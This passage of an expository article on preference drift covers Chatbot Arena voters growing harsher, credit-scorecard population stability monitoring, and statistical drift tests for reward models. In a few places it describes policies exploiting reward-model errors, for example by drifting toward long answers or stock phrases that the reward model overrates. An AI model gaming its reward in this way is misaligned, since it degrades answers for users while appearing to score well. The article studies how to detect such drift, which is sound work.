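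Language models identified techniques in the main set of dialogues slightly better when given the later labels as examples instead of the earlier ones. With 30 examples, the overlap with the annotators' labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536. Markiewicz and colleagues took this as a sign that the later labels were of higher quality. But the annotators had a calibration session after the first round, before they labelled the main set or produced the later labels, and that alone could explain the closer match.

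People's initial preference for an AI's behaviour can weaken over a month of use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AI that behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user and AI that avoids doing so. In the first interaction, people found the relationship-seeking version more engaging by 11 percentage points, but its appeal declined with continued exposure. The paper concludes that short-term preferences like those developers train on overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour.

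The longest interval between repeat ratings by a known individual is six months. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organisations rated AI-generated images of their communities from 1 to 5, and one of them later rated a subset again. The two rounds had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one point. Several were lower the second time because the rater noticed flaws they had missed before, such as a blindfold or a wrongly drawn assistive device. The researchers suggest that the rater had become more critical, though the second batch was also smaller, so the rater could give each image more attention. One person's ratings can't establish a trend, but an unusually large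 set of public votes suggests the same trend.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two language models, and vote before learning the models' names. They can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Choosing between the answers is a comparative judgement and "both are bad" is an absolute one, so researchers can use the site's records to compare how fast the two kinds of judgement change.

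In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or models with published weights. They excluded names like gemini-pro, because a company can replace the model behind the name, which left 2,231 pairs. Any change in verdicts on one of these pairs must therefore come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

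Suppose a voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and accepts nothing below a threshold $\tau$. The voter rejects both when $\max(q_a, q_b) < \tau$. Raising $\tau$ produces more rejections without changing which answer is better. To measure the trend, Chen and colleagues fitted

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023} + \text{error}.$$

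The constant $\alpha_{\text{pair}}$ accounts for how good the two models are, so $\beta$ reflects only changes over time within the same pair. $\beta$ was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average rejection rate of 17.1%. For 2024, which had 92% of the votes, it was 1.91 points a month. In a simpler check, the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Overall, the share in these pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

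The pace over a full year is less certain. Chen and colleagues convert the main estimate to about 21 points a year. Their month-by-month estimates, which allow the rate to vary, put August 2024 17.8 points above May 2023, or about 14 points a year. For pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month, or about 13 a year. A range of 13 to 23 points a year covers all these figures.

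The additional rejections replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model (by its rating over the whole period) won about two times in three, and this share showed no clear trend in 2024. Its estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change over 7.4 months. Rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months.

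The stronger model's share varied more in 2023, falling as much as 9.4 points below its May level before settling 4 to 6 points below it from December onwards. The early months contain few votes on a small set of models, so the fall is weak evidence that people's tastes changed. Even so, the evidence that comparisons are stable comes from 2024.

### The same voters, and newcomers too

To check whether the rejection rate was rising only because harsher people had joined the site, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month. Rejections by the same voter rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68. The site identifies voters by network address, so some of these voters may be several people sharing a connection.

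Newcomers also became harsher. For each month later that people joined, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". They must have brought that stricter standard with them, plausibly from using better AI elsewhere. Voters were no harsher immediately after a single encounter with a strong model.

The alternative explanations don't remove the trend, though they change its size:

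| Possible cause | Check | Rise in "both are bad" per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Different prompts | Use only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | 1.41 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Use only models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 |
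| New interface | Compare only within periods between 11 major page changes | 2.61 |
| New interface | Compare only within periods between all 56 page changes | 1.03 |
| A surge of traffic in August 2024 | Drop the last week | 1.56 |
| A few heavy voters | Drop the most active 1% | 1.65 |

A change in the prompts is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the public log contains no prompt text. The log does flag prompts that recur often, and looking only at these comes closest to holding the question fixed. Among them, the estimated trend is 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96 it could be zero. The recorded features of prompts explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded features are as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, the two together would have to explain 23% of the variation to cancel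 the trend. That is possible but would be surprising.

The drift was also largely shared across models. Chen and colleagues examined 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. Seventeen appeared to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then used pairs that did not include that model to estimate how harsh voters were each month, and subtracted this estimate from the model's own rejection rate. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month, with three models still showing a significant upward trend in rejections and one a downward trend. This shared drift makes a fixed set of reference pairs useful for auditing.

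### What a flat average can hide

Arena voters choose to spend time comparing AI models, so the general public may have become pickier more slowly or not at all. The data also end in August 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since then. People's standards may have kept pace, risen faster or levelled off.

For reward model training, the flat share of wins for the stronger model needs the most careful interpretation, because it is an average over many pairs. If the stronger model's share rises from 60% to 70% in one pair and falls from 70% to 60% in another, the average stays at 65%. If voters turned against long answers, for example, the stronger model would lose votes in pairs where it wrote more than its opponent and gain votes in pairs where it wrote less. The average could stay flat while a reward model trained on the older votes kept rewarding length.

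The votes also don't show whether voters have raised their threshold for a good answer or are examining answers more closely. A higher threshold doesn't change which of two answers a voter prefers, but closer scrutiny can, as when a voter begins to notice invented references in the answer that used to look better. Most of the image rater's changes of mind came from closer scrutiny.

### Opinions and taste over years

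Chen and colleagues point out that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that were changing, or from people who knew which system they were judging. The closest evidence for longer periods comes from surveys on other subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. The correlation was low on several issues, and many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Two rounds of labels on contested questions of value can therefore differ a great deal even if nobody has changed their mind.

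Complaints about AI-sounding prose suggest that taste in writing is changing. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Its frequency rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two experienced reviewers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing each one's year. One reviewer found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of a 2026 sample annoying, and the other found 0% and 8.3%. Because the phrase is so common, about half of 2026 papers contain at least one use that annoys a given reviewer.

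These figures can't show that readers in 2019 would have tolerated the newer uses, because the same two people judged both the old and new texts in 2026. The reviewers also co-wrote the paper and expected the recent uses to annoy them more. On hidden repeats within the main set, one reviewer gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. In a later session, one found a larger share of 2026 uses annoying (17.9%) and the other a smaller share (5.0%), so even for these two, the evidence that exposure increases irritation is mixed.

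The paper's findings about training data are more troubling for reward models, because both the raters in public preference datasets and open reward models favoured answers containing the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a rater who sees one answer gives it credit for drawing a careful distinction, whereas annoyance builds up over a whole text. If they are right, each label accurately recorded what the rater preferred at the time, but training then made the phrase so common that the preference no longer held.

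Dislike of AI prose is far from universal, however. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, edited an AI version of it, and then chose between the two, preferring the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that readers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred human prose to that of prompted AI models, while other college-educated readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. General readers may come to share the experts' view as they read more AI text, but a single round of judgements can't show whether they will.

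### Which labels age fastest

Absolute labels go out of date fastest because they depend on the standard people apply. Suppose a person accepts an answer with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - c)$, where $c$ is that standard. If 83% of people accept an answer one year and 65% the next, an 18-point drop within the Arena range, then $r - c$ has fallen from about 1.6 to 0.6. Since the answer is the same, the standard has risen by about 1. A developer who pools equal numbers of labels from the two years will estimate an acceptance rate of 74%, which is wrong for both. A comparison depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the standard cancels out.

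Comparative labels lose this protection when a change affects one answer more than the other. This is most likely with habits that users see constantly, such as stock phrases, chatty introductions and displays of affection. The relationship-seeking AI became less appealing within a month, faster than the Arena results would suggest for comparisons in general. This is a single study of an unusual behaviour, so it supports checking style labels more often but doesn't establish how quickly they become outdated.

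"Slightly better" labels are the least reliable when raters give them, and they are also the first to reverse when tastes change. If tastes shift by half a point against the answer people used to prefer, an answer that led by 0.3 points drops from 57% of votes to 45%, so the old label is now wrong. An answer that led by 2 points drops only from 88% to 82%, so its label is still right.

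## What credit scorecard monitoring offers and where the comparison fails

Lenders have decades of experience keeping a scoring model in use while the people it scores change. A credit scorecard is a statistical model that converts facts about a loan applicant, such as income and number of credit cards, into a score and then into a probability of default. Lenders use it to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Scorecards are slow and expensive to build, as du Pisanie and Visagie note in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (2020), so lenders prefer to keep one for as long as it stays accurate, and developers have the same reason to keep a reward model.

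### Why lenders watch their applicants

A credit scorecard predicts how likely a customer is to default. According to *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), default usually means missing three payments in a 12-month cycle, so a lender can't check this month's predictions until next year. If the scorecard gave 10,000 new customers an average default probability of 5%, about 500 should have defaulted by then. Chance alone would rarely push the number below 456 or above 544, so 700 defaults would show that the predictions were too low.

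In the meantime, the lender checks whether current applicants resemble those in the data used to build the scorecard. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this as comparing the original sample with a more recent one, for which repayment records typically don't exist yet. A large difference is a reason to doubt the scorecard's predictions a year before they can be compared with actual defaults, but it doesn't prove them wrong. This early check can detect only covariate shift, while the later comparison with defaults can also detect concept drift.

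Lenders may also run a challenger model, an alternative scorecard that scores the same applicants but isn't used to make lending decisions. Once the outcomes are known, the lender can check which model predicted them better. A developer can do something similar by fitting a second reward model to the newest labels and scoring the same answers with both models. The pairs of answers that the models rank differently are good candidates for human judgement. Agreement between the models is some evidence that the ranking is right, but reward models can share errors that people don't make.

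### The population stability index

The standard measure of how much the applicants have changed is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now, $p_j$, with the share when the scorecard was built, $q_j$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

If no band's share has changed, every term in the PSI is zero. A band that grows or shrinks adds a positive amount, so changes in different bands can't cancel out. The PSI is the KL divergence from the old shares to the new ones plus the KL divergence in the other direction. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) point out in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* that other common credit metrics are also classical information divergences.

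Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its usual thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis. Under these thresholds, analysts take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat a value above 0.25 as a substantial change that may require a new model.

Suppose a developer applies this to reward scores. The bands each hold 20% of the policy's answers before training, and the developer counts again partway through:

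| Score band | Before training | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 5% | 0.208 |
| Low | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Highest | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.402 |

The PSI is about 0.40, well into the range that lenders call a substantial change. But training is meant to raise scores, so any successful run will trigger this warning.

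Very little optimisation is enough to trigger a PSI alarm. Suppose the developer does no training, but has the policy write two independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the higher score. A kept answer falls in the lowest band only if both answers do, which happens 4% of the time. The shares in the five bands go from 20% each to 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36%, which gives a PSI of 0.42. Choosing between two answers moves the policy by only about 0.19 nats, a small fraction of the distances that Gao and colleagues studied.

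The PSI also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. If the new shares were reversed, running from 35% in the lowest band to 5% in the highest, the PSI would still be 0.40. A fall like that during training would need urgent attention because training is supposed to raise the scores. The average score, which developers already track, distinguishes the two cases.

Score bands become more informative once training stops. If the policy, the reward model and the generation settings all stay fixed, the distribution of scores can change only if the prompts change. Even then, higher scores don't necessarily mean better answers, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

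### What to monitor instead

During training, the PSI is more useful when applied to features that the reward model may have learned to judge badly. For answers, these include length, number of headings and lists, common opening phrases, refusals, and how often an answer cites a source or expresses doubt. For prompts, they include topic, language, length and whether the prompt starts or continues a conversation. The baseline shares should come from the prompts and answers that people labelled, because the reward model learned its scores from them.

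For the cooking assistant, a check on prompts could look like this:

| Prompt type | Labelled prompts | Current prompts | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner ideas | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Baking | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Diets for a health condition | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 0.000 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.274 |

The total is above 0.25, and four-fifths of it comes from questions about health, so the developer knows where to collect more labels. But neither figure shows whether the reward model is inaccurate on those questions, or how much harm its errors could do. Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of Default*, makes the same criticism of the PSI in banking, that it ignores how risky each band is. If baking questions had tripled from 10% instead, they would have contributed the same amount, though a bad answer about diabetes could do far more damage than one about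 bread.

Developers should always compare new data with the labelled data. If they compare each month only with the month before, a steady drift can stay below every threshold. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution and a constant spread, the PSI is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations in a month gives a PSI of about 0.02, which looks harmless. After six such months, the shift is 0.9 standard deviations and the PSI against the labelled data is about 0.8.

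A developer who downloads a public reward model may not know what the labelled prompts and answers it was trained on looked like. Lenders face a similar problem with generic scorecards, which Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring* (2024) distinguishes from bespoke ones built on a lender's own customers. The developer can record current prompts and answers as a new baseline, but this will reveal only later changes, and the reward model could already be a poor fit when the baseline is recorded.

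Some alarms come from a change in how a feature is measured. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record, every applicant gains an enquiry without becoming a riskier borrower. Similarly, a new formatting template could add headings to every answer, or a new topic classifier could move prompts between categories. Running the old and new measurements on the same saved answers will reveal such changes.

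Averages can hide changes too. In a simulation with 10,000 customers, du Pisanie and colleagues changed two attributes. The share of applicants with no recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40%, which lowered the predicted risk, while the share with no credit cards from other providers fell from 50% to 30%, which raised it. The average default probability fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%, and the PSI for the bands of predicted risk was only 0.02, but the PSI was 0.10 for enquiries and 0.20 for credit cards. A policy's average reward could likewise stay flat while longer answers raise it and missing references lower it, so developers should check features separately.

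A list of features covers only what someone thought to measure. Tests on text embeddings, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers, can detect some changes that these features miss.

### Telling a real change from chance

The PSI thresholds don't depend on the number of cases or bands, although chance affects the result much more in small samples. With $k$ bands and $n$ independent cases, the PSI averages roughly $(k-1)/n$ even when nothing has changed. For ten bands and 50 answers, that is 0.18, which is above the first threshold.

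Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often small samples cause false alarms. With ten equal bands and no real change, 23.6% of samples of 50 had a PSI of at least 0.25. The rate fell to 0.9% for samples of 100 and effectively zero for samples of 200. Using five bands instead of ten reduced the rate for samples of 50 to 2.3%. This matters when a developer splits a few hundred audited answers by topic and has only a few dozen in each group.

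They also criticise the thresholds for missing changes in large samples. When the true divergence was 0.1, the PSI reached 0.25 in 54.6% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500, again with ten bands. However, the PSI gets closer to its true value as the sample grows, and in this simulation that value is below 0.25. The low alarm rate is a fault only if a divergence of 0.1 should lead to a new model, and the thresholds provide no basis for deciding whether it should.

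A critical value solves the problem of chance. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the procedure. Draw a sample of the current size using the original shares, calculate its PSI, and repeat many times. The value that only 5% of these simulated samples exceed is the 5% critical value. du Pisanie and Visagie used a million repetitions for each setting, with equal bands:

| Bands | Cases | 5% critical value of PSI |
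|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.00017 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.00010 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.00030 |

None of the simulated samples with at least 1,000 cases and ten bands reached a population stability index (PSI) of 0.1. A PSI of 0.05 in a sample of 10,000 counts as "stable" by the usual rule, even though it is about 30 times the critical value.

These values assume independent cases. If 10,000 answers come from only 500 prompts, answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and the true critical value will be higher. A simulation that draws whole prompts at random, with all their answers, is better. A developer who monitors 20 features at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm each time it checks them.

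### How large a change matters

A statistically significant change is probably real, but it may be too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a lender whose original 100,000 applicants were half men and half women. In a new sample of 100,000, 50.5% are men. A standard test gives this difference a p-value of 0.15%, so the lender would reject the hypothesis that the population is stable, though few lenders would rebuild a scorecard over half a percentage point. A developer who logs millions of answers will often get alarms over changes this small.

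The review proposes two measures of size that don't have this problem. One is a weighted effect size:

$$\Gamma = \sum_j q_j\,\frac{\lvert p_j-q_j\rvert}{\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}}.$$

The other is overlap, $\sum_j \min(p_j,q_j)$, the share of the two distributions that falls in the same bands. An overlap of 80% means 20% of cases would have to change bands to restore the original distribution. An earlier proposal by du Pisanie and Visagie uses the largest relative change in any band, $\max_j \lvert p_j-q_j\rvert/q_j$, and lets the user set the limit.

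| Measure | Reward-score example | Change from 50% to 50.5% | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.1 and 0.25 |
| Effect size | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Overlap | 75% | 99.5% | None |
| Largest relative change | 75% | 1% | Chosen by the user; 20% in one example |

Overlap is the easiest measure to explain and the most consistent in the review's simulations. In one simulation, six attributes each shifted by about five percentage points, and their overlap was between 93% and 96%, close to the expected 95%. Their PSI ranged from 0.008 to 0.024, far below 0.1, although the average default probability had risen from 9.92% to 10.67%. The effect-size limit of 0.1 missed four of the six shifts. A limit of 0.05 caught them all, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other data.

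Chance still affects both measures in small samples, even though $n$ doesn't appear in their formulas. With 50 answers in ten equal bands and no real change, overlap averages only about 83% and the effect size averages about 0.11, which is over its limit. A sensible routine first uses a critical value to rule out chance, then measures the size of the change to decide whether it deserves attention.

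Potgieter and colleagues combine the two steps. The user first states the largest tolerable change, for example five percentage points in any band, and then runs a chi-square test to see whether the observed change is larger than that tolerance and chance together could explain. The tolerance can't exceed the share of the smallest band, so this method doesn't work well with rare categories.

The choice of bands affects all these measures. Du Pisanie and Visagie take ten bands that each held 10% and now alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, but merging neighbouring bands leaves five that still hold 20% each, so the PSI drops to 0. Very narrow bands cause the opposite problem. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small band can dominate the PSI. Where such extremes are likely, it recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure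 that can't exceed $\ln 2$.

The PSI becomes infinite if even one new case falls in a band that was empty in the original data. This happened in the review's simulations because a few customers had larger outstanding balances than any in the original sample. This may be a nuisance for a lender, but it is useful for a developer to know when a model produces answers of a kind that nobody labelled. It therefore makes sense to count those answers separately and use overlap for the rest.

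Rare but serious failures also need to be counted separately. If dangerous medical advice rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of answers, the increase adds only 0.006 to the PSI and lowers overlap by 0.4 percentage points. The largest relative change would be 400%, but that measure is also sensitive to noise in small bands. In the review's simulations, it flagged income as unstable even though the income distribution hadn't changed.

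Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures shows how much a change affects the model's predictions. To find that out, a lender needs repayment records, and a reward model developer needs to audit the model's accuracy with fresh labels.

### What US bank regulators now expect

Guides to model monitoring often cite SR 11-7, guidance that the US Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC announced the change to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

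SR 26-2 keeps both parts of the lenders' routine, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Monitoring evaluates whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model persistently misses the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The guidance also mentions benchmarking against other models, its closest equivalent to a challenger model.

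SR 26-2 leaves the thresholds and the frequency of checks to each bank, and states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists details that SR 26-2 lacks but the 2011 guidance it replaced had, including early warning metrics and specific benchmarking procedures. A developer looking for a ready-made procedure will therefore find less in the new guidance.

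A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models. A bank could argue that it applies to a conventional reward model, which returns a number and generates no text. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning would be excluded. The guidance addresses neither case, and it isn't directed at AI companies.

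In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners, which it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the US administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests matching monitoring thresholds to a system's expected variability and rate of change, and tracking both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Both suggestions suit reward models, but the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

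### Where the comparison fails

The population of loan applicants changes mostly for reasons unrelated to the scorecard's mistakes, such as a marketing campaign or a recession. Some people learn what raises a credit score, but each gets only a few attempts. A policy gets far more attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that the reward model overrates. The policy's outputs therefore tend to shift toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

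Measures of population change can't detect this tendency. In the earlier length example, the overlap with the labelled lengths would be zero whether the policy moved to answers under 50 words or to answers of 250 to 350 words. The reward model would still rank every pair of short answers correctly but would rank every pair of long answers incorrectly, and training pushes the policy towards the long answers.

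A bank can also verify a default more reliably than a developer can verify a preference. The bank chooses its definition of default, but payment records then show whether each borrower meets it. When people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, they changed 32% of their verdicts. A reward model that disagrees with 30% of fresh labels may therefore be badly out of date or close to the best possible accuracy, and the developer has to find out which.

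In other ways, developers are better placed than lenders. They can have people judge today's answers within days, while a lender waits a year to see who repays. They can also have any answer judged, including those with low scores, whereas a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Early warnings are useful for reward models because human judgements are expensive, not because they are slow. A population stability index (PSI) on prompt types costs almost nothing to compute, and it is best used to decide which answers to pay people to judge.

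A lender can check a scorecard by waiting. After 12 months, it knows whether last year's customers defaulted, which is what the scorecard predicted. But if a reward model's developer waits 12 months and then asks people to judge last year's answers, their judgments reflect this year's preferences. If they disagree with the reward model, it may have been wrong last year, or people may have changed their minds since. Distinguishing between these explanations requires labels from both dates.

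Preference change can also leave the PSI at zero. Du Pisanie and Visagie describe the equivalent for lenders, a recession in which the share of applicants in each score band stays the same but more people in every band default. Lenders eventually see the missed payments. Chatbot Arena voters became harsher towards models that hadn't changed. If their prompts had also stayed the same, the distribution of answers would not have changed either, and no check on prompts or answers would have detected the harsher voting.

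## Testing for drift without new labels

The population stability index checks one feature at a time, and only features someone chose to measure. Other tests, which also need no human judgements, compare prompts and answers as whole texts or use the reward model's uncertainty.

Five signals are available before anyone labels anything:

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix | New topics, languages and tasks | Changes within a category; changes in the policy |
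| Answer length and format | Longer answers, more lists, stock phrases | Changes in content, such as invented references in an answer of the usual length |
| Text embeddings | Changes in subject or wording that nobody thought to list | Whatever the embedding leaves out, which may include small factual errors |
| KL divergence from the policy that wrote the labelled answers | Changes in answer probabilities, including those that no listed feature captures | Prompt shift; whether the change affects quality |
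| Disagreement among reward models | Answers that the labels leave open to several scores | Errors that all the reward models share |

A change in prompts also changes the answers, so a developer needs to separate prompt shift from output shift. One way is to test the prompts alone, then have the current policy answer a sample of the labelled prompts. Any difference between those answers and the labelled answers must come from the policy or its generation settings.

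KL divergence is informative only if the developer measures it from the model that produced the labelled answers. Developers usually measure it from the model the policy started from, but the labelled answers may have come from a different one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which raters had compared answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers note that the usual KL penalty doesn't address this mismatch. Estimating the divergence from the model that produced the labelled answers requires answer probabilities from both models. If that model belongs to a competitor that doesn't share its probabilities, the developer can compare embeddings of the answers instead.

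### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of texts by their average similarity. If old and new answers come from the same distribution, an old answer should be about as similar to a new answer as to another old one.

A function called a kernel, $k(u,v)$, measures the similarity of two embeddings. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2s^2}$, is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. A common choice for $s$, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is the median distance between all pairs of embeddings. For $n$ old answers $x_i$ and $m$ new answers $y_j$, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate:

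$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.42 among old answers, 0.46 among new ones and 0.41 between the two groups. The estimate is then $0.42 + 0.46 - 0.82 = 0.06$. To find out whether chance could produce a value that large, the developer runs a permutation test:

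1. Pool the old and new answers.
2. Shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the MMD again for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat $B$ times and calculate the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach 0.06, then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$, and a developer testing at the 5% level concludes that the answers have changed. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses the same formula to compare bacterial samples.

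The test works because, if nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary and every shuffle is as likely as the real grouping. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size. The guarantee holds only if the developer shuffles the right units. All answers to one prompt should move together, as in simulations for the PSI. If the old and new answers respond to the same prompts, the developer should swap them only within each prompt.

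Shuffling takes time on large samples. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version without shuffling that runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ in power, the ability to detect a real change. That version may suit a daily check on thousands of answers, but it is a poor choice for a rare topic with only a few dozen.

### A classifier that separates old answers from new

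An MMD of 0.06 has no everyday meaning, and it doesn't reveal what changed. A classifier can help with both problems. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the method in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new answers, and mark each one as old or new.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict which answers are new.
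4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

All answers to the same prompt should go into the same set. Otherwise the classifier can recognise the prompt, and its result can be mistaken for evidence of a change in style.

Guessing gives an accuracy close to 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test answers. With 1,000 test answers, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test will detect the change 94% of the time with 1,000 answers but only 41% of the time with 200. An accuracy near 50% therefore means only that this classifier found no shift in this sample. A better classifier or a larger sample might find one.

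The classifier's accuracy also limits how much the old and new answers can overlap. No classifier can be more accurate than 1 minus half the overlap, so a true accuracy of 60% means that the overlap is at most 80%.

To see what changed, the developer reads the answers that the classifier most confidently marked as new. For the cooking assistant, these might all end with a page of tips. Reading the answers also helps the developer avoid overreacting. If the policy starts ending every recipe with "Enjoy your meal!", a classifier can reach 100% accuracy even if the reward model still ranks the recipes as well as before. The developer can remove the phrase and retrain the classifier to see whether anything else has changed.

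Studies disagree about which test is more sensitive. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers on different subjects from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. A small neural network distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every trial, while the full MMD test did so in 91%. But *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron, 2016) found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detected differences less often than dedicated statistical tests. This is probably partly because accuracy counts only right and wrong guesses, and because the method uses its data inefficiently. A developer can easily generate thousands of answers, so losing some sensitivity to learn what changed is usually worthwhile. MMD is the safer choice when there are few examples.

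### Disagreement among reward models

Both of these tests treat every visible change alike, whether or not it affects the scores. A more relevant signal is how much the scores differ within an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answers. If several models fit the labels equally well but score a new answer differently, the labels don't determine its score.

The comparison between reward models must use the gap between two answers' scores, because two models can predict the same preferences while their scores differ by a constant offset. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) warns that high variance in an ensemble's scores can come from such offsets alone.

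In a 2023 experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out labels. For a chat assistant, the mid-sized ones averaged 68.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on a summarisation task lowered their agreement further, so disagreement responded to the shift in outputs.

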